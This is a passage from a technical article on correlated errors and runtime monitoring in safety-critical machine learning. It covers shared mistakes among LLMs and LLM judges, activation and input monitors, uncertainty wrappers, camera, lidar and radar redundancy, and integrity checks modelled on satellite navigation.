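Suppose one pair agrees on 95% of familiar images and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 90% and 70%. The line has a slope of 2, so a network with 92% accuracy on familiar images should have about 74% on the new ones. (In practice, researchers first transform the percentages so that the relationship is closer to linear.)

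The method outperformed earlier ways of estimating accuracy without labels, and an engineer can check whether agreement follows a line in the new setting. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and the impossibility result of Garg and colleagues shows that it can't be.

The check can also succeed when the estimate is wrong. In the earlier example, 30% of scans show a shadow, which is harmless in world A and a sign of disease in world B. Suppose every network classifies all the shadowed scans as healthy. If two networks agree on a fraction $a$ of the usual scans, they agree on $0.7a + 0.3$ of the new mix, so the points for all pairs lie exactly on a line. In world A, accuracy follows the same line, and a network that is right on 90% of the usual scans is right on 93% of the new mix, as predicted. In world B, it is right on only 63%, but the prediction is still 93% because the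 networks agree exactly as often as in world A.

### Separately built language models

Models that differ only in seed or architecture still have a lot in common, so models built by different companies might be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on a Stanford University one. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

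This measure is useful for a system that compares two models, because when both are wrong, the comparison raises an alarm only if their answers differ.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford | 60% | 33% |

One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Comparing their answers would have missed nearly all these errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the models.

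Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. On the Stanford data, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to two models' agreement on wrong answers, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added about 7 points, sharing an architecture added about 8, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Kim and colleagues mention a parallel study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

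Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because a well-written multiple-choice question contains at least one tempting wrong answer. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and where it does, two accurate models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. This could explain some of the trend with accuracy, but probably not all of it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

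Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a judge answers 80% correctly. The judge marks the model's answer as correct if it matches the judge's own answer.

| | Errors independent | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2% | 9% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 58% | 74% |

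In the first column, the two models choose the same wrong answer a third of the time, as they would if they guessed randomly among three options. In the second, they do so 60% of the time. The independent judge underestimates the model's accuracy because it marks right answers as wrong whenever it makes a mistake itself. The judge in the second column overestimates it. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They recommend using questions with known answers to correct the estimate for each pair of model and judge.

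The same issue now affects N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. The results of Kim and colleagues come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how often such versions would fail together. But programs from one language model are again random draws from a single population, and programs from another company's model may tend to fail on more of the same inputs than expected.

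### Which kinds of diversity help?

The cheapest changes leave the most in common:

| What differs | What the channels still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Architecture, data, labels, task, sensor | Training and running each extra network |
| Architecture | Data, labels, task, sensor | The same, plus development and maintenance |
| Training data | Task, sensor, often the labelling rules | Collecting and labelling a second data set |
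| Task | Sensor, often the same recordings | New labels and a way to compare different outputs |
| Sensor | The scene, and often power, mounting and location | Hardware, calibration and new training data |

Using different architectures probably helps a little. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, pairs of models with different architectures shared fewer errors than pairs with the same one, but the difference was small compared with the agreement that remained. Abe and colleagues' results with mixed ensembles also suggest a small benefit.

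Splitting an existing data set between two networks weakens each one, as the results with bagging suggest, and doesn't fill gaps in the original data. A second data set collected in other places and labelled by other people is more likely to remove a gap that both networks share, but it costs much more. Even then, both data sets can have the same omissions if their labellers follow the same instructions.

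Giving the second network a different task can change which inputs are hard for it. One network might recognise pedestrians and vehicles while another estimates the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. An overturned trailer may not belong to any class the first network was trained to recognise, but the second could still estimate the distance to its surface. In such cases, Littlewood and Miller's covariance could be small or even negative. However, the second network can't confirm that an object is a pedestrian. Hidden objects are also missing from the image that both networks use, and only a different sensor can address that problem.

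A second channel can be worth having even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose the main model's error has a variance of 1, and compare two possible partners. The first is a copy trained from another seed, whose error has the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 with the main model's. The second uses another method and is less accurate, with an error variance of 2, but its error has a correlation of only 0.2 with the main model's.

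| Partner | Error variance of the plain average | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from another seed | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Less accurate, different method | 0.89 | 1.22 |

The average with the less accurate partner is slightly better, and the spread now exceeds the error variance instead of being about a tenth of it. But the models also disagree more often when the main model is right, which causes more false alarms.

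In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat the amount of credit a safety argument gives to diverse machine-learning components as a design choice. An engineer who wants to claim that the combination is more reliable than its better component needs evidence about joint failures. That evidence is most informative when collected in conditions where the main model already performs badly.

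## What can a monitor outside the model add?

The members of an ensemble all repeat the same task, whereas a monitor only has to assess whether the model's output can be used, which is often easier. For example, a monitor can detect heavy rain in a camera image without identifying the traffic sign ahead. But many monitors use the same image as the model, or even the model's internal values, so they can fail for the same reasons.

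### Monitors that read the model's activations

The monitors that share the most with a model read its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested one such monitor on OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. OpenVLA was run on five simulated tasks, with 20 trials of each. Placing a black rectangle over part of every image reduced the number of successful trials from 57 to 17 out of 100.

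At each step, the monitor converts a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a score between 0 and 1. Mahato and Ren fitted the weights to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps and from successful trials. Within failed trials, the monitor ranked steps close to failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972, using the best of the three layers they tried. A baseline that slightly altered the image and measured how much the robot's actions varied scored 0.496, no better than chance.

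The AUROC of 0.972 is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in new situations. The fitting and evaluation runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the monitor may have learned to recognise particular trials, or how far a task had progressed. When the image was shifted sideways or vertically instead of partly covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so it couldn't test the monitor. On undisturbed images the monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per trial, even though Mahato and Ren had chosen the alarm threshold on those same trials. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on undisturbed images too.

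Mahato and Ren did not test new starting positions, a physical robot or a fallback that acts on the warnings. They used simple rules, which nobody audited, to determine when each failure began. They also did not check whether a monitor that used the images directly would have done as well, so it is unclear what the activations added.

An activation monitor inherits any information loss that occurs before the layer it reads, including the feature collapse described earlier.

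### Monitors that read the model's input

A monitor with its own network or decision trees can keep information that the model discards. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, built such a monitor, called Risk Advisor. They run the finished classifier on its own training data, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train ten tree-based models to predict the mark from the input. If the ten models give an average error probability of $p$, then

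$$\text{risk score} = p + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, as in an ensemble, but the split doesn't change how inputs are ranked by their chance of error, because the score depends only on $p$. The score peaks at $p = 2/3$, so an input with a 90% chance of error scores 1.37, less than the 1.50 of an input with a 50% chance. This matters little for an accurate classifier, which rarely has error probabilities that high, and ranking on $p$ itself would avoid the problem.

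Risk Advisor usually ranked errors better than the classifiers' own uncertainty scores across nine data sets. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.87 for a random forest on census data, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 for a large image network on CIFAR-10. It fell from 0.75 to 0.72 for a random forest trained on American heart patients and tested on patients from several countries.

Risk Advisor works with any classifier, but it learns from the same records and labels as the classifier, so it inherits the gaps and mistakes in that data. If the classifier is a large network that fits its training data perfectly, Risk Advisor also has no errors to learn from.

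Robots need a monitor that looks ahead, because an action can be harmless now and make an accident unavoidable later. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. Its training target at step $t$ is

$$y_t = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\hat{Q}_{t+1},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if a safety violation occurs and 0 otherwise, $\hat{Q}_{t+1}$ is the critic's own risk estimate for the next step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain violation has a risk of 1 when it happens, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. In this way the critic learns to recognise the actions that lead to a violation.

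The critic also estimates how much evidence supports its risk estimate, using the evidential approach described earlier. The network outputs $\beta$, $\nu$ and $\alpha$, and the variance of the estimate is $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$. Larger values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ mean more evidence. If either the risk or this variance exceeds its threshold, a separately trained recovery policy takes over.

In one simulated test, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Shithil and Liu then changed the appearance and layout of the scene. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares in the last columns.

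| Critic, on shifted block plucking | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate only (earlier method) | 0.66 | 61% | 71% |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 54% | 84% |
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 63% | 85% |
| SEVI | 0.80 | 73% | 88% |

SEVI was the best of the four, but it still missed 27% of unsafe runs, compared with 8% on familiar scenes. In a physical test of inserting a USB plug, it missed 43% of unsafe runs after the shift. During training, however, the robot had 15 unsafe events per three-hour session with SEVI, compared with 35 with the earlier method using the same recovery policy. That comparison used three sessions per method, and Shithil and Liu do not claim a guarantee.

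The critic receives the same camera views as the robot's control policy. In the USB test, both also receive force readings, which can reveal a jammed plug that the cameras don't show. If the cameras miss an obstacle that the robot hasn't yet touched, the critic has no more information about it than the policy does.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) also predict safety from the controller's own camera images. Their monitor compresses recent images, forecasts future ones in compressed form, and passes the forecast to an evaluator that labels it safe or unsafe. For a simulated racing car, where "safe" means on the track, the most accurate version had an F1 score of 94.6% at 60 frames ahead and 79.0% at 180 frames. F1 combines the share of "safe" predictions that are right with the share of safe cases found. Between those two horizons, the share of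 unsafe outcomes that the monitor labelled safe rose from 18% to 36%.

Mao and colleagues therefore prefer to report a recalibrated probability with a conformal error bound. At 180 frames, the same predictor's calibration error was only 0.0002 after recalibration. A probability also allows a more cautious threshold than the one used for the yes-or-no label. These figures all come from familiar conditions, and the method assumes that danger is visible in the images. As Mao and colleagues point out, a camera can't show the stress inside an aircraft component.

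### The uncertainty wrapper

A monitor can also treat the model as a closed box and look at the conditions around it. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany have developed this idea since 2019 as the uncertainty wrapper. It separates three sources of error:

- Model fit covers the mistakes that remain even in good conditions. Ordinary testing measures them.
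- Input quality covers conditions within the intended use that make the task harder, such as rain or a dirty lens.
- Scope compliance covers use outside the conditions for which the developers built and tested the model, for instance in another country.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how the parts fit together:

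1. Developers list factors that could affect input quality and decide how to measure each one.
2. An algorithm builds a decision tree that uses these factors to divide cases into groups with different error rates.
3. Developers count the model's errors in each final group, or leaf, on new labelled data that represent the intended use.
4. For each leaf, the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level.
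5. A separate check estimates the probability that the system is outside its scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with an approved region.

The smallest useful tree has two leaves. Suppose a sign-recognition model is tested on 1,200 images, and the tree splits them by whether a rain sensor is wet. For a leaf with $k$ errors in $n$ independent cases, a standard upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the rate $u$ at which so few errors would have a probability of only 0.1%:

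$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.001$$

| Leaf | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.4% |
| Rain | 200 | 20 | 10% | 18% |

Without the tree, the engineer would know only the overall error rate of 2.5%, a quarter of the rate observed in rain. Near a border, the scope check might give a 5% chance that the car has left the approved country. A cautious engineer counts every output outside that country as wrong, so the bound on a dry day is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.024 = 7.3\%$.

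The wrapper doesn't use the image of the sign, so it can't identify which of two images taken in the rain the model has misread. It also can't account for a factor that nobody listed. For example, if snow leaves the rain sensor dry, the wrapper will report 2.4% in a snowstorm. The bound for rain applies to the mixture of drizzle and downpour in the test data, so it may be too low in a region with heavier rain.

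How independent the wrapper is of the model depends on how it measures factors such as rain. Gerber and colleagues mention both a rain sensor and a neural network trained to detect rain. The rain sensor keeps working when mud covers the camera, but a network that reads the camera image may fail along with the model.

A decision tree's hard splits can look arbitrary, because a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may receive a very different error bound from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives with a pedestrian detector on simulated street scenes. Random forests had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree, 0.119 against 0.122. But the part of the score caused by underestimating risk rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.059, and the other four alternatives were worse still. A safety engineer would probably accept the single tree's abrupt changes in the error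 bound to avoid underestimating risk.

### Traffic signs and blood cells

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a wrapper on series of photographs taken as a car approaches a German traffic sign. They digitally added rain, darkness, dirt and six other defects, in combinations based on German weather records. The network misread 7.9% of the images. A majority vote over its readings so far in each series reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

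The vote needs a separate uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the risks of ten images at 10% each would give one in ten billion, but that assumes the errors are independent, and the same dirt on the lens can affect all ten images. Groß and colleagues instead added factors to the tree, such as the share of earlier images that agree with the vote. The table compares this method with simpler rules on the same votes. Lower is better in both columns.

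| Risk assigned to the vote | Brier score | Part due to underestimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| That of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all the risks | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Smallest risk so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Largest risk so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with the extra factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplication has a slightly better Brier score than using the latest image, but it underestimates risk far more. With the extra factors, the wrapper could assign its lowest error bound, 0.72%, to 66% of cases at a stated confidence of 99.9%.

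That confidence is probably too high. The calibration data came from only 392 original series, which Groß and colleagues copied 28 times with different weather, and images of one sign are far from independent. The researchers also left out the scope check. Because the weather was artificial, the study could not show how well a real rain sensor would work.

The same problem is easier to see in medicine. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied wrappers to flow cytometry, in which a machine illuminates blood cells one at a time and records the light they scatter and emit. Small neural networks identify each cell's type from these records. The data included about 65,000 measurements from each of 100 healthy donors. The wrappers estimated uncertainty from factors including how crowded a cell's neighbourhood was and whether the network had given similar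 cells the same label. Adding up all the cells' error bounds gave a range for the share of each cell type in a sample.

For natural killer cells, the hardest type to identify, the best wrapper lowered the Brier score to 0.0043, from 0.0051 with a basic wrapper. For B and T cells, which the networks already identified very accurately, factors beyond the basic measurements didn't help. Wide ranges indicated different problems in different samples. In one sample, two cell populations overlapped, so the laboratory would need new blood or other markers. In another, Jöckel and colleagues judged that the network was right and the human labels were wrong.

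In a third sample the network really was wrong, and the range was too narrow to include the true share. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that dependence in the calibration data contributed. The 2.3 million calibration measurements came from only 33 people. If most cells in a leaf come from two or three donors, its bound is a poor guide to the next patient. The wrapper also used no outside information here. It calculated its factors from the same measurements and the networks' own labels, so a badly stained sample would distort both the networks' labels and the wrapper's estimates.

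### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors only detect unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is a different task from detecting errors, and Jaeger and colleagues raised the same objection to how researchers evaluate confidence scores. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 unfamiliar inputs wrong and 45 of 900 familiar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch 40 of the 85 errors, and 60 of its 100 alarms would be false.

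Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on four kinds of classifier, using its risk score to find errors and its epistemic score to find unfamiliar inputs. They found that success at either task did not guarantee success at the other.

| Training data and new group | AUROC for errors | AUROC for the new group |
|---|---|---|
| Census records of men; women added in the test | 0.79–0.87 | 0.48–0.57 |
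| White wines; red wines added in the test | 0.66–0.75 | 0.81–0.91 |

On the census data, the monitor found errors well but could barely tell women's records from men's, perhaps partly because a tree trained only on men can't learn to split on sex. (Lahoti and colleagues write that the AUROC for telling them apart was always above 0.5, but their results include one of 0.48.) On the wine data, the monitor easily recognised red wines but was only moderately good at finding errors.

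One reply is that error detectors need examples of errors, and developers may have none from situations they didn't foresee. An unfamiliarity detector can still raise an alarm in those situations. Another reply is that unfamiliarity matters even when the output is right, because the test results no longer apply. The wrapper's 2.4% bound does not cover a country where nobody tested the model, so the wrapper's scope check is useful even if it predicts no errors.

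The robot results support using both signals. Across the three tasks in Shithil and Liu's study, intervening when either risk or uncertainty was high led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than intervening on risk alone, and 31.1% fewer than intervening on uncertainty alone. For evaluation, a monitor's record on unfamiliar inputs still can't replace a count of the errors it misses, as Guérin and colleagues point out.

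### Shifts that affect the monitor

A learned monitor can also receive inputs unlike its training data. Mao and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of the effect. On normal racing-car images, their evaluator classified 0.42% of unsafe images as safe. On 500 strongly shifted images, it classified 52.78% of the unsafe ones as safe, and its F1 score fell from 99.6% to 63.9%. The shifted images came from the monitor's own forecasts, which look blurred and distorted compared with real images, so one part of the monitor created the shift that made another part fail.

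Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by adapting the evaluator to each image as it arrives. They make several altered copies, for example by rotating the image or changing its contrast, and adjust the evaluator so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more decisive. This requires no labels. It lowered the share of unsafe images called safe to 7.07%, but the F1 score recovered only to 81.7%. If the 500 images were split evenly between safe and unsafe, the adapted evaluator must have rejected about a quarter of the safe ones. The benefit was much smaller for a simulated pole-balancing task, where the share of unsafe images called safe fell only from 21.5% to 16.7%. If the evaluator judges every copy safe for the same wrong reason, the adjustment makes it more confident in its mistake.

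Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal bounds to widen in driving situations unlike any in the training data. But they fix the width for each range of predicted probabilities in advance, so an unfamiliar situation gets a wider bound only if the prediction happens to fall into a range with a wider one.

A monitor that gets worse under shift can still be useful, as long as it doesn't get worse at the same time as the model. Suppose a car is in an unsafe position 1% of the time in familiar conditions and 20% of the time after a shift, and the shift affects the monitor as it affected Mao and colleagues' evaluator. The share of time when the car is unsafe and the monitor misses it rises from 0.0042% to 10.6%, a factor of about 2,500. The car's deterioration contributes a factor of 20 and the monitor's a factor of about 126.

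## What do redundant sensors add, and when do they fail together?

If fog hides a pedestrian from a camera, a monitor that relies on the camera's images can't detect the pedestrian either. A sensor that measures something other than visible light may still detect the pedestrian. Most automated vehicles combine cameras with radar, lidar or both.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the light that reaches it. The image shows colour, texture and lettering, but software has to infer distance from it. Lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light covers about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled about 120 metres, to an object 60 metres away and back. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which in cars usually have a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. It also measures how fast an object is approaching, but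 it gives only a coarse picture of the object's shape.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Overexposed areas | Extra noise if the sun shines into the receiver | No effect |
| Darkness | Noisy, low-contrast images | No effect | No effect |
| Fog and smoke | Low contrast | Weak echoes, false nearby points | Very little effect |
| Rain | Blur, drops on the lens | Lost points, false echoes from drops | Some weakening in heavy rain |
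| Dust and dirt | Low contrast, dirty lens | False echoes, blocked window | Little effect in the air, more from wet dirt on the cover |
| Reflective surfaces | Mirror images | Missing or misplaced points | Ghost objects from indirect echoes |

*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving data set, defines visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the power it receives from distance $R$ is

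$$P_{\text{received}} \propto P_{\text{emitted}}\, e^{-2\alpha R},$$

where $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog. If fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, an echo from the limit of visibility has $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of its power in clear air. A sensitive receiver may still detect it. But the fog also reflects part of the pulse, and if this reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar reports a point in the fog instead. It can therefore miss a real obstacle and report a false one at the same time.

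Radar avoids most of this because fog droplets are much smaller than its wavelength. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) puts their radius at no more than 15 microns, less than a hundredth of the wavelength. Raindrops are much closer to the wavelength in size. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), earlier studies found that fog and rain have negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. A survey, *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), reports that systems navigating by lidar alone drifted badly in dense smoke.

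Simulated tests can exaggerate radar's advantage. Both *FogDrive* and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* add bad weather to the camera and lidar data but leave the radar data clean. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* does this partly because no validated model of radar degradation exists. A detector's score on such data can't confirm that radar is immune to weather, because the data were generated on that assumption.

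Bad weather can make a camera useless. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a set of real recordings that deliberately includes bad weather, by camera image quality. In 9 sequences, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no objects were visible. In another 28, the images were partly covered. The weather may have degraded the lidar and radar in these sequences too, and radar can pick up indirect echoes even in clear weather.

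### A radar in place of the second camera

In the earlier example, two cameras each missed 0.1% of obstacles in clear air and 20% in fog, and both missed the same obstacle about 0.2% of the time. Suppose we replace the second camera with a radar that misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear air and 0.2% in fog.

| Weather | Share of time | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
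| Clear | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Fog | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.095% | 0.105% | about 0.002% |

Replacing the second camera with a radar cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of almost 100, although the radar is no better than the camera in clear air. The joint rate is still 1.8 times the product of the two sensors' overall miss rates, because fog makes the radar slightly worse and the camera much worse. However, it is well within the limit of one joint miss in 5,000 obstacles (0.02%), which the two cameras exceeded.

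A rare condition that affects both sensors can undo this. Suppose slush covers both sensors for 0.1% of driving time, and each then misses half of all obstacles, independently of the other. This adds 0.025 percentage points to the joint miss rate, twelve times the total from clear weather and fog, and the pair no longer meets the limit. Improving the radar further in fog would barely help, but a heated cover or a different mounting position might.

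The benefit also depends on how the car combines the sensors. The joint miss rate applies only if the car reacts when either sensor reports an obstacle. The table compares this rule with others, including some that use a lidar with the same miss rates as the camera.

| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|
| Camera or radar | 0.002% |
| Both camera and radar | 1.2% |
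| At least two of camera, radar and lidar | 0.20% |
| Any of camera, radar and lidar | 0.0004% |

A car that brakes only when its camera and radar agree misses more obstacles than one that uses the camera alone. The majority vote misses about 100 times as many obstacles as the first rule, despite using an additional sensor, because in fog the camera and lidar often both miss an obstacle and outvote the radar. Rules that react to any one sensor cause more false alarms. If each of the three sensors raises one false alarm per 100 hours, the car brakes unnecessarily about three times per 100 hours.

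### Checking measurements against each other

Sensors that measure a quantity such as distance allow a finer check than a vote. Satellite navigation has long used such a check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. A fifth gives it a redundant measurement, and with a sixth it can usually work out which satellite is faulty. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) mentions sudden jumps in a satellite's clock and fake signals as possible faults.

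The same calculation works for three sensors that measure the distance to an obstacle as 50.1, 49.8 and 62.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres:

1. The best estimate, here the average, is 53.97 metres.
2. The residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the estimate, are −3.87, −4.17 and 8.03 metres.
3. The test statistic is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the variance: $96.85 / 0.25 \approx 387$.
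4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each measurement beyond the one needed. It then exceeds 13.8 only once in 1,000 cases, so a value of 387 almost certainly means a fault.
5. To find the fault, the system leaves out each measurement in turn. Without 62.0 the statistic drops to 0.18. Without either of the others it stays above 280. The system excludes 62.0 and uses the average of the remaining two, 49.95 metres.

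Now suppose the obstacle really is 62 metres away, and the first two sensors are lidars that both received echoes from a cloud of exhaust at 50 metres. The calculation doesn't change, so the system discards its only correct measurement. If the third sensor had also measured the distance to the cloud, all three would agree and the test would find no fault. The statistic measures disagreement, so it identifies the wrong sensor only when most of the others are right.

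The test also depends on the stated standard deviation. With an overstated value of 3 metres, the statistic would be 10.8 and the 12-metre discrepancy would pass the test. Understating the standard deviation would cause frequent false alarms.

### The protection level

A fault can be too small to detect and still shift the estimate. The protection level is an upper bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if such a fault is present. In the form Bruvik and colleagues use, it is

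$$\text{protection level} = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma_{\text{est}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the largest fault the test might miss, measured by its effect on the residuals, and $g$ converts it into an error in the estimate. In the second term, which allows for ordinary noise, $\sigma_{\text{est}}$ is the standard deviation of the estimate and $k$ depends on the required probability.

In the example with three distances, suppose at most one sensor is faulty and the test may miss a fault once in 1,000 cases. The largest fault to allow for is about 4.1 metres. A fault that size shifts the average by a third as much, 1.4 metres. Ordinary noise adds up to 0.95 metres with 99.9% probability, so the protection level is about 2.3 metres.

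The system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe. If the alert limit is 5 metres, the car can use the estimate. If it is 2 metres, the system must declare itself unavailable even when the three measurements agree perfectly, because a dangerous fault could go undetected.

The protection level bounds the error only for the faults included in its model. If all the sensors can be wrong by the same amount, no finite protection level exists, because a shared error of any size shifts the estimate without changing the residuals. Engineers therefore list the possible combinations of faults and assign each a probability. Satellite operators have historical records for estimating these probabilities.

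### Landing an aircraft by camera

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM to a neural network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the surveyed runway corners should appear in the image, and tests the differences between the calculated and predicted corners. Four corners supply eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom.

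One typical mistake placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could fit both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the statistic exceeded the threshold. When Valentin and his coauthors applied the same artificial error to all their validation images, the statistics were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the method detects large errors of that type, but it doesn't establish how well it detects smaller ones.

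Surveyors measured the runway, so part of the check comes from outside the network. But the four corner measurements all come from one image and one network. If the camera comes loose and tilts, all four corners shift together and fit a slightly different aircraft orientation almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less effective as the errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors.

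The check also uses the network's own standard deviations, which Valentin's team expect to be reliable only on images similar to the training data. They found the network slightly overconfident even on validation images and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%, which would lower the test statistic by 31%.

Bruvik and colleagues added protection levels to this method and tested them in simulation. For a camera 1 kilometre from the runway, the bound on the error along the flight path was over 400 metres when the network located the runway's four corners, and below 26 metres when it located 30 points along the runway's edges. At 2 kilometres, using an inertial sensor to supply the aircraft's orientation reduced the bound from over 700 metres to below 140 metres.

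The improvement from using 30 points assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful for points in one image. The assumed fault rate is also doubtful. Neural networks have no fault records like those for satellites, so the researchers assumed that each point is faulty once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. With four corners, two would then be faulty in about 6 of every 100 million images, far below the total risk budget of one in 100,000. But a misidentified runway edge can displace two corners at once. If a tenth of the images with a faulty corner had a second one, double faults would occur in about 4 of every 100,000 images, which is four times the total budget. The method can't monitor double faults with only four corners.

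### One network for all the sensors

RAIM compares measurements before using their combination. Many driving systems instead train one network to combine, or fuse, camera and lidar data. This can improve accuracy because the network can match a few lidar points to a shape in the image. But a fused network is a single channel with one set of weights and one output, so a monitor has no second output to compare it with.

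A fused detector can fail when only one sensor does, because it depends on both. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested three fused detectors with each sensor removed. Each score combines how well a detector finds objects with how accurately it describes them, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.107 |
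| SB-BEVFusion | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.244 |
| UniBEV | 0.685 | 0.653 | 0.424 |

BEVFusion lost almost a quarter of its score without the cameras, although the lidar data were undamaged. SB-BEVFusion, a modified version that Essl's team trained on examples with one sensor missing, lost almost nothing. The lidar data therefore contained enough information, but the original network had not learned to work without the images. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also removes sensors at random during training, kept 87.9% of its score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar.

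A damaged sensor poses a different problem from a missing one because the network still receives its data. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested the fused detector Focals Conv-F with noise in one sensor and with simulated weather that degraded both. They then added small trained modules to correct the damaged features. The table gives average precision for detecting cars, out of 100, and includes published results for another fused detector, RoboFusion.

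| Condition | Focals Conv-F | With repair modules | RoboFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.9 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Noise in lidar | 81.5 | 82.5 | 76.6 |
| Noise in camera | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 | 86.5 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 | 85.3 |

Focals Conv-F tolerated noise in either sensor but lost roughly half or more of its score in bad weather. RoboFusion lost very little in the same kinds of weather, so the simulated sensor data probably still contained most of the necessary information. Thai and colleagues treat the published scores only as context because test details may have differed. *DepthFusion* (2025) also reports small losses for a fused detector, averaging 4.63 points out of 100 across many kinds of damage and less than 3 points in bad weather.

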